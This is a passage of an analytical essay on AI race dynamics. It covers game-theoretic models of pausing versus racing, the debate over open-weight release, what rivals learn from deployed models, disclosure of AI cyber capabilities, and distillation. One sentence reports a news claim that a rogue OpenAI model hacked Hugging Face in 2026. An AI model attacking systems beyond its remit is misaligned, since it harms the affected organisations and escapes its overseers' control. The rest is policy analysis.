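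Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance might require being many steps ahead. If AI progress were measured in levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival that can steal weights need never fall that far behind. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A lasting lead therefore looks difficult, though gaps in test scores may be a poor guide to military power or to models that companies have not released.

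Even a state that won without a war would have to control the AI system it had built. The faster the final leap in capability, the less time it would have to test methods of control. Katzke and Futerman add that the few people in charge of such a system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies. An American victory could therefore end American democracy, even if the purpose of winning was to protect it.

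### When pausing pays

People often answer calls for a halt by saying that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway. As the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observes, they are assuming that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think a better model is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and races only if it doesn't.

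*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to show how one game can turn into the other. Each of two states either pauses to make its system safe or races. Winning safely is worth 1, and in the simplest case losing to a safe winner is worth 0. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both equally.

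Suppose the states are equally capable, and a state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time. If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, the payoff from racing alone is 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1), or 0.57. If a catastrophe is four times as bad, the payoff falls to 0.20. The table gives one state's payoff for every combination, and the other state's payoffs mirror it.

| | Catastrophe costs 1, rival pauses | Catastrophe costs 1, rival races | Catastrophe costs 4, rival pauses | Catastrophe costs 4, rival races |
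|---|---|---|---|---|
| **This state pauses** | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| **This state races** | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.18 |

If a catastrophe means a loss of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better to race whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.28 each, although they would get 0.50 each if both paused. If the loss is 4, the game is a stag hunt, in which a state does better to pause if its rival pauses but loses less by racing if its rival races. With these numbers, the game changes from one to the other when the loss from a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of winning. Above about 8.9 times, a state does better to pause even if its rival races.

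In a stag hunt, restraint still depends on each state trusting the other to hold back. If the loss from a catastrophe is 4, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 31% chance that its rival will too. If the loss is 2, the game is still a stag hunt, but the chance has to be at least 79%. Katzke and Futerman's illustration gives each state 10 if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, an 11% chance that the rival will hold back is enough. They conclude that checks on a rival could work even if they were far from perfect. This depends on mutual restraint being worth much more than racing alone.

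A lead can give the two states different incentives. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 2, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused. According to Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, but the rival should race, because racing against a pausing leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If stolen weights reduced the leader's chance from 88% to 73%, both should race. If the theft made them equal, they would be in a stag hunt and might both pause. The exact figures mean little, but the example shows that a theft can make restraint harder or easier, depending on how much of the gap it closes.

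### What the results depend on

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers, which they admit are very uncertain. If racing carried a 5% risk, the prisoner's dilemma would last until the harm from a catastrophe reached about 2.9 times the value of winning, instead of 1.6 times. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the dilemma would end at about 0.8 times. So restraint becomes more attractive when racing looks dangerous and when losing to a safe winner looks bearable.

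The model also assumes that a state that pauses removes the risk completely and can still win. This makes pausing look better than it would if safe superintelligence took decades to achieve, as Barnett and Scher think it might.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by ranking the outcomes. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on these numbers a state still never does worse by racing. It gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races.

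Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore also depends on the claim that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They argued in 2025 that no real race had begun, since governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries and many of the best models were openly available. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, the United States might prevent a race by holding back and could start one by rushing ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

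According to Roussel and colleagues, the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in one model. The model includes states' beliefs about the costs and about when AGI will arrive, as well as the returns states earn along the way. Those returns matter because a government may fear the outcome of the race and still benefit from every step towards it. Another RAND study, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), finds that cooperation could become possible once a model includes accumulating dangers such as misuse and loss of control. As in Roussel and colleagues' model, the shared danger makes cooperation worthwhile.

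Governments will act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and cite opinion polls, open letters, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes founded since. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump insisting in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins, which suggests that the American government still values victory highly.

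The agreement among these papers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Leonard Dung is an author of three of them, and two of Roussel's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Readers can check the mathematics, but the choice of what to include in it reflects the authors' views.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

A state that wants to hold back still has to know whether its rival is doing the same. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its word without exposing its other military secrets. Such inspections are easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is kept separate from it.

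AI in general fails that test, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass. They argue that it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and that a state could keep its training computers separate from those that run its military systems. They concede that dispersed training would make the project harder to detect, so a treaty would have the same weakness as deterrence by sabotage. Separating the project from civilian work may also be harder than they suggest, because the companies closest to building such a system also sell models to the public. An inspector who sees how they train a model may learn trade secrets unrelated to the treaty.

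Another of their examples shows how a modest improvement in verification could change a government's decision about whether to build a superintelligence. Suppose the United States is 90% confident that it could control one, but thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. Building then carries a 10% chance of ruin, and holding back carries a 20% chance of either ruin or Chinese dominance. A government concerned only with national survival would consider those two outcomes equally bad, so it would build. If inspections reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%, the same government would do better to hold back.

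## The case for open release and resilience

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on keeping model weights away from China, and Hendrycks and colleagues' plan depends on keeping them away from terrorists. Other writers and companies think relying so heavily on secrecy is a mistake. They would let anyone download the weights of capable models and put more effort into making societies harder to attack. Some argue that rivals will steal closed models anyway. Others stress that open models help defenders, or that sharing a technology makes rivals less afraid of it. These arguments are independent, and the one about theft is the weakest.

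### If rivals will steal the weights anyway

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, used the threat of theft to argue for open release in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter of July 2024. Meta was then releasing the weights of its best models, while some Americans wanted companies to keep theirs closed so that China could not use them. Zuckerberg replied that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal, and that most technology companies are far from being able to prevent it. He concluded that closed models would end up with a few big companies and the adversaries who steal from them, while startups, universities and small businesses would go without.

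Chavez, a former head of public policy at Google Cloud, compared Zuckerberg's letter with an essay that OpenAI's Sam Altman published the same month, which favoured tighter control and regulation. Chavez began by asking whether anyone can prevent AI espionage. Zuckerberg's argument depends on the assumptions that nobody can and that theft is quick and easy.

Keeping a model closed can delay a rival even when theft is likely, because theft takes time and sometimes fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a model stays valuable for a year and a rival has a 60% chance of stealing it, which would take six months. Closing it would then leave the rival without a copy for an average of 8.4 of those twelve months, whereas open release would provide one on the first day. Zuckerberg himself now writes, in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, that a lead of just two months is worth a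 great deal, and he supports the export controls that slow foreign laboratories.

Another flaw in the argument is that theft by a state differs from release to everyone. A government that steals a model gains most if nobody else has it, so it has good reason to keep its copy secret. Open release also gives the model to criminals and terrorists, few of whom could have stolen it from a well-defended company.

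Advocates can reply without assuming any theft. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reported in August 2026 that Chinese companies lead in open-weight models and that their best ones, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, rival top American systems. If so, closing American models denies China little, and anyone who wants to run a model on their own machines will choose a Chinese one. This argument is much better than the one about theft, but it depends on how far open models trail closed ones, and it doesn't justify releasing a model well ahead of anything rivals have.

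### Meta since the letter

Meta has not followed the letter consistently. In *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about which models it opened. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to retreat from open release. Business Standard gives a commercial reason for the change, the poor reception of Llama 4 that year.

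Meta returned to open release in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a single graphics card. In October it released a much larger model with 816 billion parameters, described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Two high-end Apple desktop computers can hold the whole model, so someone with the weights may need little hardware to run a single copy.

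Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that the model's licence requires a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model as an online service. DeepSeek's licences have no such limit. Zuckerberg writes about access for everyone, but Meta's licence restricts that access where it would help Meta's larger competitors.

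### Giving defenders the same tools

Zuckerberg's second argument is that open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find its flaws and install the fixes. In Meta's essay, he imagines that if only one person had a superintelligent system for cybersecurity, that person could break into almost anything. If everyone had such a system, he argues, people would use it to repair their own software and the whole network would become safer.

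Business Standard reported that in 2026 a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. The company reportedly had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Developers of closed models could avoid this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, much as Anthropic gave the makers of Firefox access to Mythos. However, a small organisation may be attacked before any developer has considered vetting it.

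Zuckerberg also expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers, and so to get more out of the same model. This is plausible when the police face a lone criminal, but much less so when a hospital faces a foreign intelligence service. Defenders also have to install each fix on every machine, because an attacker may need only one unpatched machine.

Open release also lets outsiders examine the model itself. Bostrom suggests in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that this might help safety more than capability, because developers get plenty of objective feedback about what a system can do but less about whether it is safe. They can therefore fool themselves more easily about safety, and outsiders may correct them.

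Bostrom doubts Zuckerberg's hope that having many AI systems would keep any one of them in check. If developers all build on the same open code, their systems may share a flaw and fail together. Bostrom also imagines a future in which engineering a destructive microorganism is cheap and protecting against one is extremely expensive. Giving everyone equal tools would then favour the attackers.

### Less reason to fear a rival

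The argument most relevant to the security dilemma is that shared access makes a rival's success less frightening. Bostrom reasons that developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of advanced AI, even if someone else builds it first, have less reason to put speed before safety and should find it easier to cooperate. Roussel and colleagues' model supports this, since restraint became more attractive when the loser still received part of the value of winning.

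Bostrom mainly worries that sharing algorithms and code also makes the race closer, so that the leader can no longer take the kind of safety pause Aschenbrenner has in mind without risking its lead. The leader faces the same problem if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version. More competitors make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

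When everyone has the same algorithms, who is ahead depends largely on computing power and data. Zuckerberg's position is therefore more coherent than it first appears, because a country with most of the world's advanced chips can give its models away and still do more with them than anyone else. But for the same reason, open release will not reassure a rival that export controls have left short of chips.

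Bostrom considers a compromise in which a developer shares its work early on, when most of it would spread anyway, and stops when the dangerous stage arrives. He points out that a policy the developer can reverse does not commit it to sharing the benefits later. Meta's changes of course since 2024 show how quickly a company can reverse such a policy. A rival can count on keeping weights it has already downloaded, but it can learn little from them about the models a developer has kept back, which are the ones the rival has most reason to fear.

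A developer can also be open about some things and closed about others. Bostrom thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good as long as it doesn't give away too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about goals and governance. He is less sure about openness about capabilities, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Two states that fear each other's secret projects might get some of the reassurance of open release by telling each other what their models can do, without handing over the weights.

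### How Chinese developers and officials explain it

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that keeping a model closed gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology is changing fast. He said that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up, and that DeepSeek's lasting value lay in its staff and what they learn. He described open release as more cultural than commercial, and said it earns a company respect.

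Chinese officials talk more about the risk of countries being excluded from AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share China's experience and products, especially with poorer countries. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published at the conference, called for international open-source communities and argued that sharing basic resources would make AI easier to adopt and avoid duplicated investment.

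Liang's reasoning resembles Zuckerberg's, except that Liang expects competitors to catch up through their own research. In his speech, Li expresses the fear of being shut out that Bostrom hoped sharing would relieve. But Liang and Li both spoke for a side that was behind at the time, and a follower has more to gain from openness than a leader. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that Beijing might yet restrict open releases to protect its strategic interests. China's behaviour if its companies take the lead will be better evidence of its commitment to openness than anything its officials say now.

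### Preparing for rivals to catch up

Supporters of resilience assume that rivals, and eventually criminals, will have models comparable to today's best, and ask what a society should repair or protect before then. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. Engineers could then find and patch flaws in critical infrastructure with the unfinished model while the developer finishes training it.

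For biological and chemical threats, Zuckerberg would focus on controlling physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He also wants regulators to test and approve new treatments faster. The Centre for Future Generations also calls for stricter oversight of laboratory equipment and closer protection of sensitive biological databases. It wants national teams to watch for signs of misuse, such as AI-written attack code, and to rehearse their responses in regular cross-border exercises.

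Most of these measures should not alarm anyone, because a repaired power grid or a faster vaccine programme protects a country without threatening its neighbours, much like the window bars in Jervis's example of the householder. The checkpoints are an exception, because a government could also use an advanced model to attack foreign systems, and a rival could not easily tell whether it was doing so.

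Resilience also takes time to build, and some defences take much longer than others. A browser maker can send out a fix within days, but a new vaccine usually takes far longer. Zuckerberg accepts that the government may need access to new capabilities before others have them. That is possible only if the developer delays release and nobody steals the weights in the meantime. Resilience is therefore a good policy whether or not companies release their models, and the time it takes gives them a reason to protect the weights at least until the defences are ready.

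Zuckerberg is less worried about biology than many people are, because people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but few have. He would change the open-release strategy if harmful cases began to appear, but that would be too late for models whose weights were already public. Özcan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could have serious consequences.

### Release according to assessed risk

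*Beyond the Binary* proposes a middle course in which developers open a model only as far as its assessed risk allows. Experts would first test what the model could contribute to particular threats, such as an attack on infrastructure, and compare the results with agreed limits. The Centre for Future Generations expects that most models could still be released to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded the limits but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they would not receive the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

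Testers have to assume that users will remove a model's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues say that anyone with the weights can do this cheaply by training the model a little further, and that well-meaning users sometimes do it by accident. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release, but users may be able to undo that too. Licences offer little more protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's earlier models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited this.

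A bigger difficulty is that the developer decides whether its own model is safe to release. Meta checked Muse Spark Open against its own framework and reported that the model met the thresholds for release. Zuckerberg has promised that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria and review each release. That is better than leaving the decision to him alone, but outsiders still have to trust the company. Business Standard reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration had told developers it would not put open-weight models through voluntary safety tests.

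Companies that judge for themselves can also reach very different decisions. The Centre for Future Generations contrasts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. Opus 4 is a closed model, and Anthropic warned that it might help people make chemical or biological weapons. DeepSeek released R1's weights openly, and by July 2025 the updated model scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure the danger Anthropic was concerned about, so the scores do not prove that R1 was equally risky. But if one developer openly releases a dangerous capability, people can get it however cautious other developers are.

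Every university approved to download the weights becomes another place to steal them from, and many will have weaker defences than the developer. Sandboxes avoid this problem but limit what researchers can do. Tiered release matters most for models that are more capable than any already available to download, and these are also the models thieves have the most reason to steal.

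## What rivals learn from watching a deployed system

Tiered release controls who can download a model, but a rival can learn a great deal without having a copy. It may discover that something is possible, find clues to how the developer did it, practise countering it, or recover equipment and code that the owner has used in the field. None of this requires the rival to train its own model on the system's outputs.

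### Proof that something works

A research team has limited computing power and many ideas, most of which will fail. When a competitor shows that one of them works, the team knows where to direct its computing power. An early example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, and could do new tasks after seeing a few examples. The design was familiar, but few people had known that making it so much larger would work. Huawei and its partners presented a Chinese model with up to 200 billion parameters in April 2021. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, which it built to match GPT-3's size and roughly its performance.

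OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, but its paper gave the model's size, design and amount of training text. Imitators therefore had a partial recipe as well as proof that such a model was feasible, and it is hard to say which helped more. They still had to find the chips, data and engineers. Proof of feasibility helps most when a rival already has these and is unsure how to use them.

### Clues to the method

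Users can also see how long a model takes to answer, what each answer costs and where the model fails. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. But users could tell that the model worked through a problem before answering, because they had to wait for the answer and pay for the hidden text. OpenAI also published charts showing that results improved with more reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and when the model spent longer on a problem.

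Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks and calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

DeepSeek probably learned something from o1, but it had already published a reinforcement learning method for mathematical problems in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. It later used the same method to train R1. OpenAI's release may mainly have shown DeepSeek that work it was already doing deserved far more computing power.

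### Practice in countering it

A rival can learn to defeat a system without knowing how to build one. In Ukraine, both armies fly small drones that pilots steer by radio. Each side listens for the other's signals and jams them, and the other side then changes frequency, so a drone that works well one month may be nearly useless a few months later. In 2024 Russia began using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio link to jam, and Ukraine soon built its own. A radio-controlled drone has to exchange signals with its pilot, so its owner can hide them only by not flying it.

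A public AI model lets rivals practise defending against it. A foreign security agency could have the model attack a test network thousands of times and use the results to improve its own defences. The model's owner would lose some military advantage, but the rival would have less reason to fear the model.

### Recovered equipment and code

Attackers leave code behind in the networks they enter. *The Dangerous Diffusion of Cyber Operations* (Buchanan, 2016) describes a 2013 intrusion at the US Department of Labor that some analysts attributed to a state. The intruders used a previously unknown flaw in Internet Explorer 8. After researchers discovered the attack and made it public, the code went into standard kits that much less skilled attackers could use. Microsoft released a patch, but many people were slow to install it. Buchanan cites a study that found attackers target such flaws five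 times more often once the flaws are public.

In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA hacking tools at least a year before the tools leaked. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from traces of an attack it had observed. The leak came in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tools. Within three months, North Korean and Russian hackers had used one of them, EternalBlue, in the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

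Some operations give away much less. One of Buchanan's examples is Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Such code can be fitted so closely to one target that it is of little use elsewhere. An AI system that attacks from its owner's servers is also partly protected, because the victim may recover the attack code and the flaw it used, but not the model that found the flaw. The model loses that protection if it runs on a drone that is captured or inside the victim's network.

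### When to show a capability

A state can avoid most of these losses by keeping a system secret, but a secret system cannot deter anyone. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study this problem for "clandestine capabilities", which depend on a weakness that a rival could repair if it knew of it. A way into the enemy's software, unlike a new tank, may stop working once the enemy hears of it. The rival may not believe a state that merely claims to have such a capability, but if the state proves the claim, the rival may learn enough to remove the weakness.

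Scholars had mostly expected states to keep such capabilities hidden. *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that revealing them can benefit a state during a long peacetime competition, depending on how unique the capability is and how well the rival is likely to respond. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give an example from 1983, when the United States published intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Both conditions favoured disclosure, because the Americans had other ways to listen and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

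The case for keeping a capability secret can change over time, as it did with American submarine tracking. In an interview with International Security (2021), Long explained that in the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because it had few other ways to get the same warning of war and expected the Soviets to find a countermeasure if they learned of it. A spy ring led by John Walker gave the secret away. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of the capability and talked about it openly, because it believed the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew why they needed them.

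The value of revealing a capability also depends on timing. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, it can reveal a capability to make the rival back down, but Long warns that the rival may fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. He thinks disclosure works best in peacetime, when a state can use it to influence what its rival builds. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may reveal something to make competitors spend money on countermeasures.

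### An AI system for cyber operations

The table applies Green and Long's two conditions to illustrative weaknesses that an AI system might find or exploit.

| | The target can repair it quickly | Repairs take the target a long time |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker has no substitute** | Conceal it. *A software flaw that gives the only way into a network.* | It depends on how long repairs take. *A flaw in industrial equipment that is expensive to replace.* |
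| **The attacker has substitutes** | It depends on how many. *One of dozens of flaws in the same system.* | Reveal it if there is something to gain. *One of several weaknesses in old equipment that the target cannot easily update.* |

AI affects both conditions. An attacker whose model finds many flaws can reveal one as proof and still have others to use. But a target with a good model of its own can find and repair flaws faster. As an invented example, suppose an attacker knows of forty flaws in a rival's systems and reveals one. If the rival repairs only that flaw, the attacker still has thirty-nine. If the rival is alarmed enough to search its systems with AI, and it finds and repairs two-thirds of the rest, the attacker has thirteen.

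The model's general ability to find flaws is easier to reveal than any particular flaw, because fixing one flaw does not stop the model from finding others. Green and Long suggest showing a capability's effects while hiding how it works, as the United States did with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. Anthropic did something similar when it publicised how many Firefox bugs its partners had fixed with Claude Mythos Preview. A foreign government could infer, without Anthropic attacking anyone, that the model would also be good at finding flaws to attack.

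However, a rival that cannot counter an ability may try to build it instead. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed this spread of technology in *Correspondence*, an exchange about Green and Long's article. The problem is especially serious for AI, where a competitor can redirect its research within weeks of learning that something is feasible.

Complete secrecy also has a military drawback. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a system may perform badly if its operators never practise with it in realistic conditions. A secret cyber model could train on simulated networks, but these are often easier to attack than real ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, uses simulations that have no active defenders.

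### How far behind open models are

If rivals learn a lot from deployment, they should catch up quickly. The available measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, because outsiders can test both. Most of the leading open models in early 2026 were Chinese, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of how far Chinese companies trail American ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It had found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch compared models using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about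 the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The estimate depends on what counts as catching up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch's main method can count a slightly lower score as a match. If the open model has to score higher outright, the average lag is six months. Epoch says the true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not release all their best models.

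Cyber skills show a somewhat different pattern. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. It did worse on longer simulated attacks. One was a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had fewer of these long tests and treats them as weaker evidence.

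Later tests suggest that open models still lag well behind the leading models at cyber tasks. In a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, reported by The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on its own cyber index at six to seven months. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the higher figure does not prove that the gap has widened since July.

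A leader needs to know how long rivals will take to match its newest model, but the lag measures only the age of the closed models that open ones can now match. AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

These figures also do not show how the followers caught up. They may have learned from watching the leader's releases, but they may also have trained on its outputs, stolen its methods or hired its former staff. They may have read the same published research, or had the same ideas a few months later. Release dates can also mislead, because a leader may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If the leader starts holding its best models back for longer, the measured lag shrinks even if its rivals have learned nothing.

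### Restricted release

Developers have begun to limit access to the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. Whether restricting access to a model lengthens that time depends on how rivals learn. Suppose a rival needs six months to build a comparable model, and the developer restricts access for the first three. If the rival has to use the original before it can make progress, it will finish after nine months. If it can learn enough from the announcement to begin, it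 will finish after six, and the restriction will only have kept outsiders from misusing the original for those three months.

Rivals learned about Mythos's capabilities from Anthropic's announcements, and AISI confirmed that Mythos was a large advance. Repairs to Firefox provide further clues because its code is public. Attackers can study a repair, work out the flaw it fixes and target people who have not updated.

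A foreign government without access still has to guess what the restricted model can do and whether American agencies are using it to attack. Developers can ease the fear of attack a little by repairing widely used software. A safer Firefox protects Chinese users too, although Chinese companies cannot use Mythos to check their own systems. Restricted release therefore looks most defensible when it is temporary and the repairs reach people without access.

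### A warning about encryption

In December 2026 the American government had to decide how much to reveal about a discovery. On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told the government about recent findings that affected the security of some encryption already in use. The NSA and two other agencies judged in a joint statement that the advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The statement did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

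Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on newer encryption methods. But an American official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare said his company had been briefed on something important but could not yet give all the details, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

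Rivals therefore learned that AI had helped to find a weakness worth looking for, and that the weakness affected encryption in current use. The agencies also told organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers, so the weakness may lie in the older methods it replaces. Experts quoted by Hindustan Times pointed to one of these, 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography. But the government had already been urging the same upgrade because of quantum computers, so the advice does not narrow the search much.

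On Green and Long's conditions, the case for secrecy was mixed. A new way to break common encryption would be hard to replace, which favours concealing it. But upgrading the encryption is slow. Officials in the United States and elsewhere want to finish by 2031, and ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* cites a report that only 27% of companies are set to take the necessary precautions in time. If the United States only wanted to read foreign messages, this delay would make disclosure less damaging. But it relies on much of the same encryption, so the delay also gives it a reason to warn people early.

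Even a quick upgrade cannot protect messages that a rival has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later, and the warning may help them find a way to read it sooner. But the joint statement predicts that advanced AI capabilities will spread to criminals and American adversaries anyway. If that is right, silence would have delayed them only for a limited time, and American organisations would have had less reason to hurry. The warning probably did more good than harm, provided that the details stay secret for long enough. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that thieves might be able to steal code-breaking methods from the AI companies, and each additional company that learns the details could leak them.

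### Learning or independent invention

If Chinese researchers find a similar weakness in 2027, the timing alone will not prove that the warning helped them. The best evidence would be dated records of their work. Notes or experiments from before December 2026 would point to independent invention, as DeepSeek's paper of February 2024 does for part of R1. A sudden change in staff or computing power soon after the warning would suggest that they had learned from it, especially if they had neglected the subject until then.

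Similar results are weaker evidence of a leak or copying than shared details that the problem does not require, such as an odd design choice or the same mistake. Competent teams often reach the same solution to the same problem, but shared details of this kind would suggest that the rival had seen inside the original work instead of learning only from the announcement.

Even good records can leave doubt about why a rival changed its behaviour. Long attributes the change in Soviet submarine operations to Walker's spying, and the timing fits. Holmes gives a broader explanation, in which Western submarine hunting was improving and longer-range missiles let the Soviets follow an old preference for defence. The Soviets might have moved their submarines closer to home without Walker, though perhaps later.

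For AI, researchers could compare how long rivals take to match capabilities that developers release widely, announce but restrict, or keep entirely secret. If rivals matched secret capabilities as quickly as widely released ones, they would be learning little from deployment. If they matched restricted capabilities as quickly as widely released ones, but took much longer to match secret ones, they would be learning mostly from the announcement. The comparison would have to cover many capabilities of similar difficulty, because developers tend to restrict the ones that are hardest to reproduce. Researchers would also need to know when developers first had the secret capabilities, and developers rarely publish those dates.

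## What rivals can copy from a model's outputs

When a developer sells access to a model, a rival can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make small, cheap versions, but American companies now accuse Chinese competitors of doing this to their models without permission. Distillation gives a rival some of the model's ability, whereas a rival that learns only that something is possible must still work out how to do it. People disagree about how much ability distillation passes on.

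### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small "student" network to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher". For a language model, the student's loss at each step, which training tries to reduce, is

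L = −Σ p(v) ln q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

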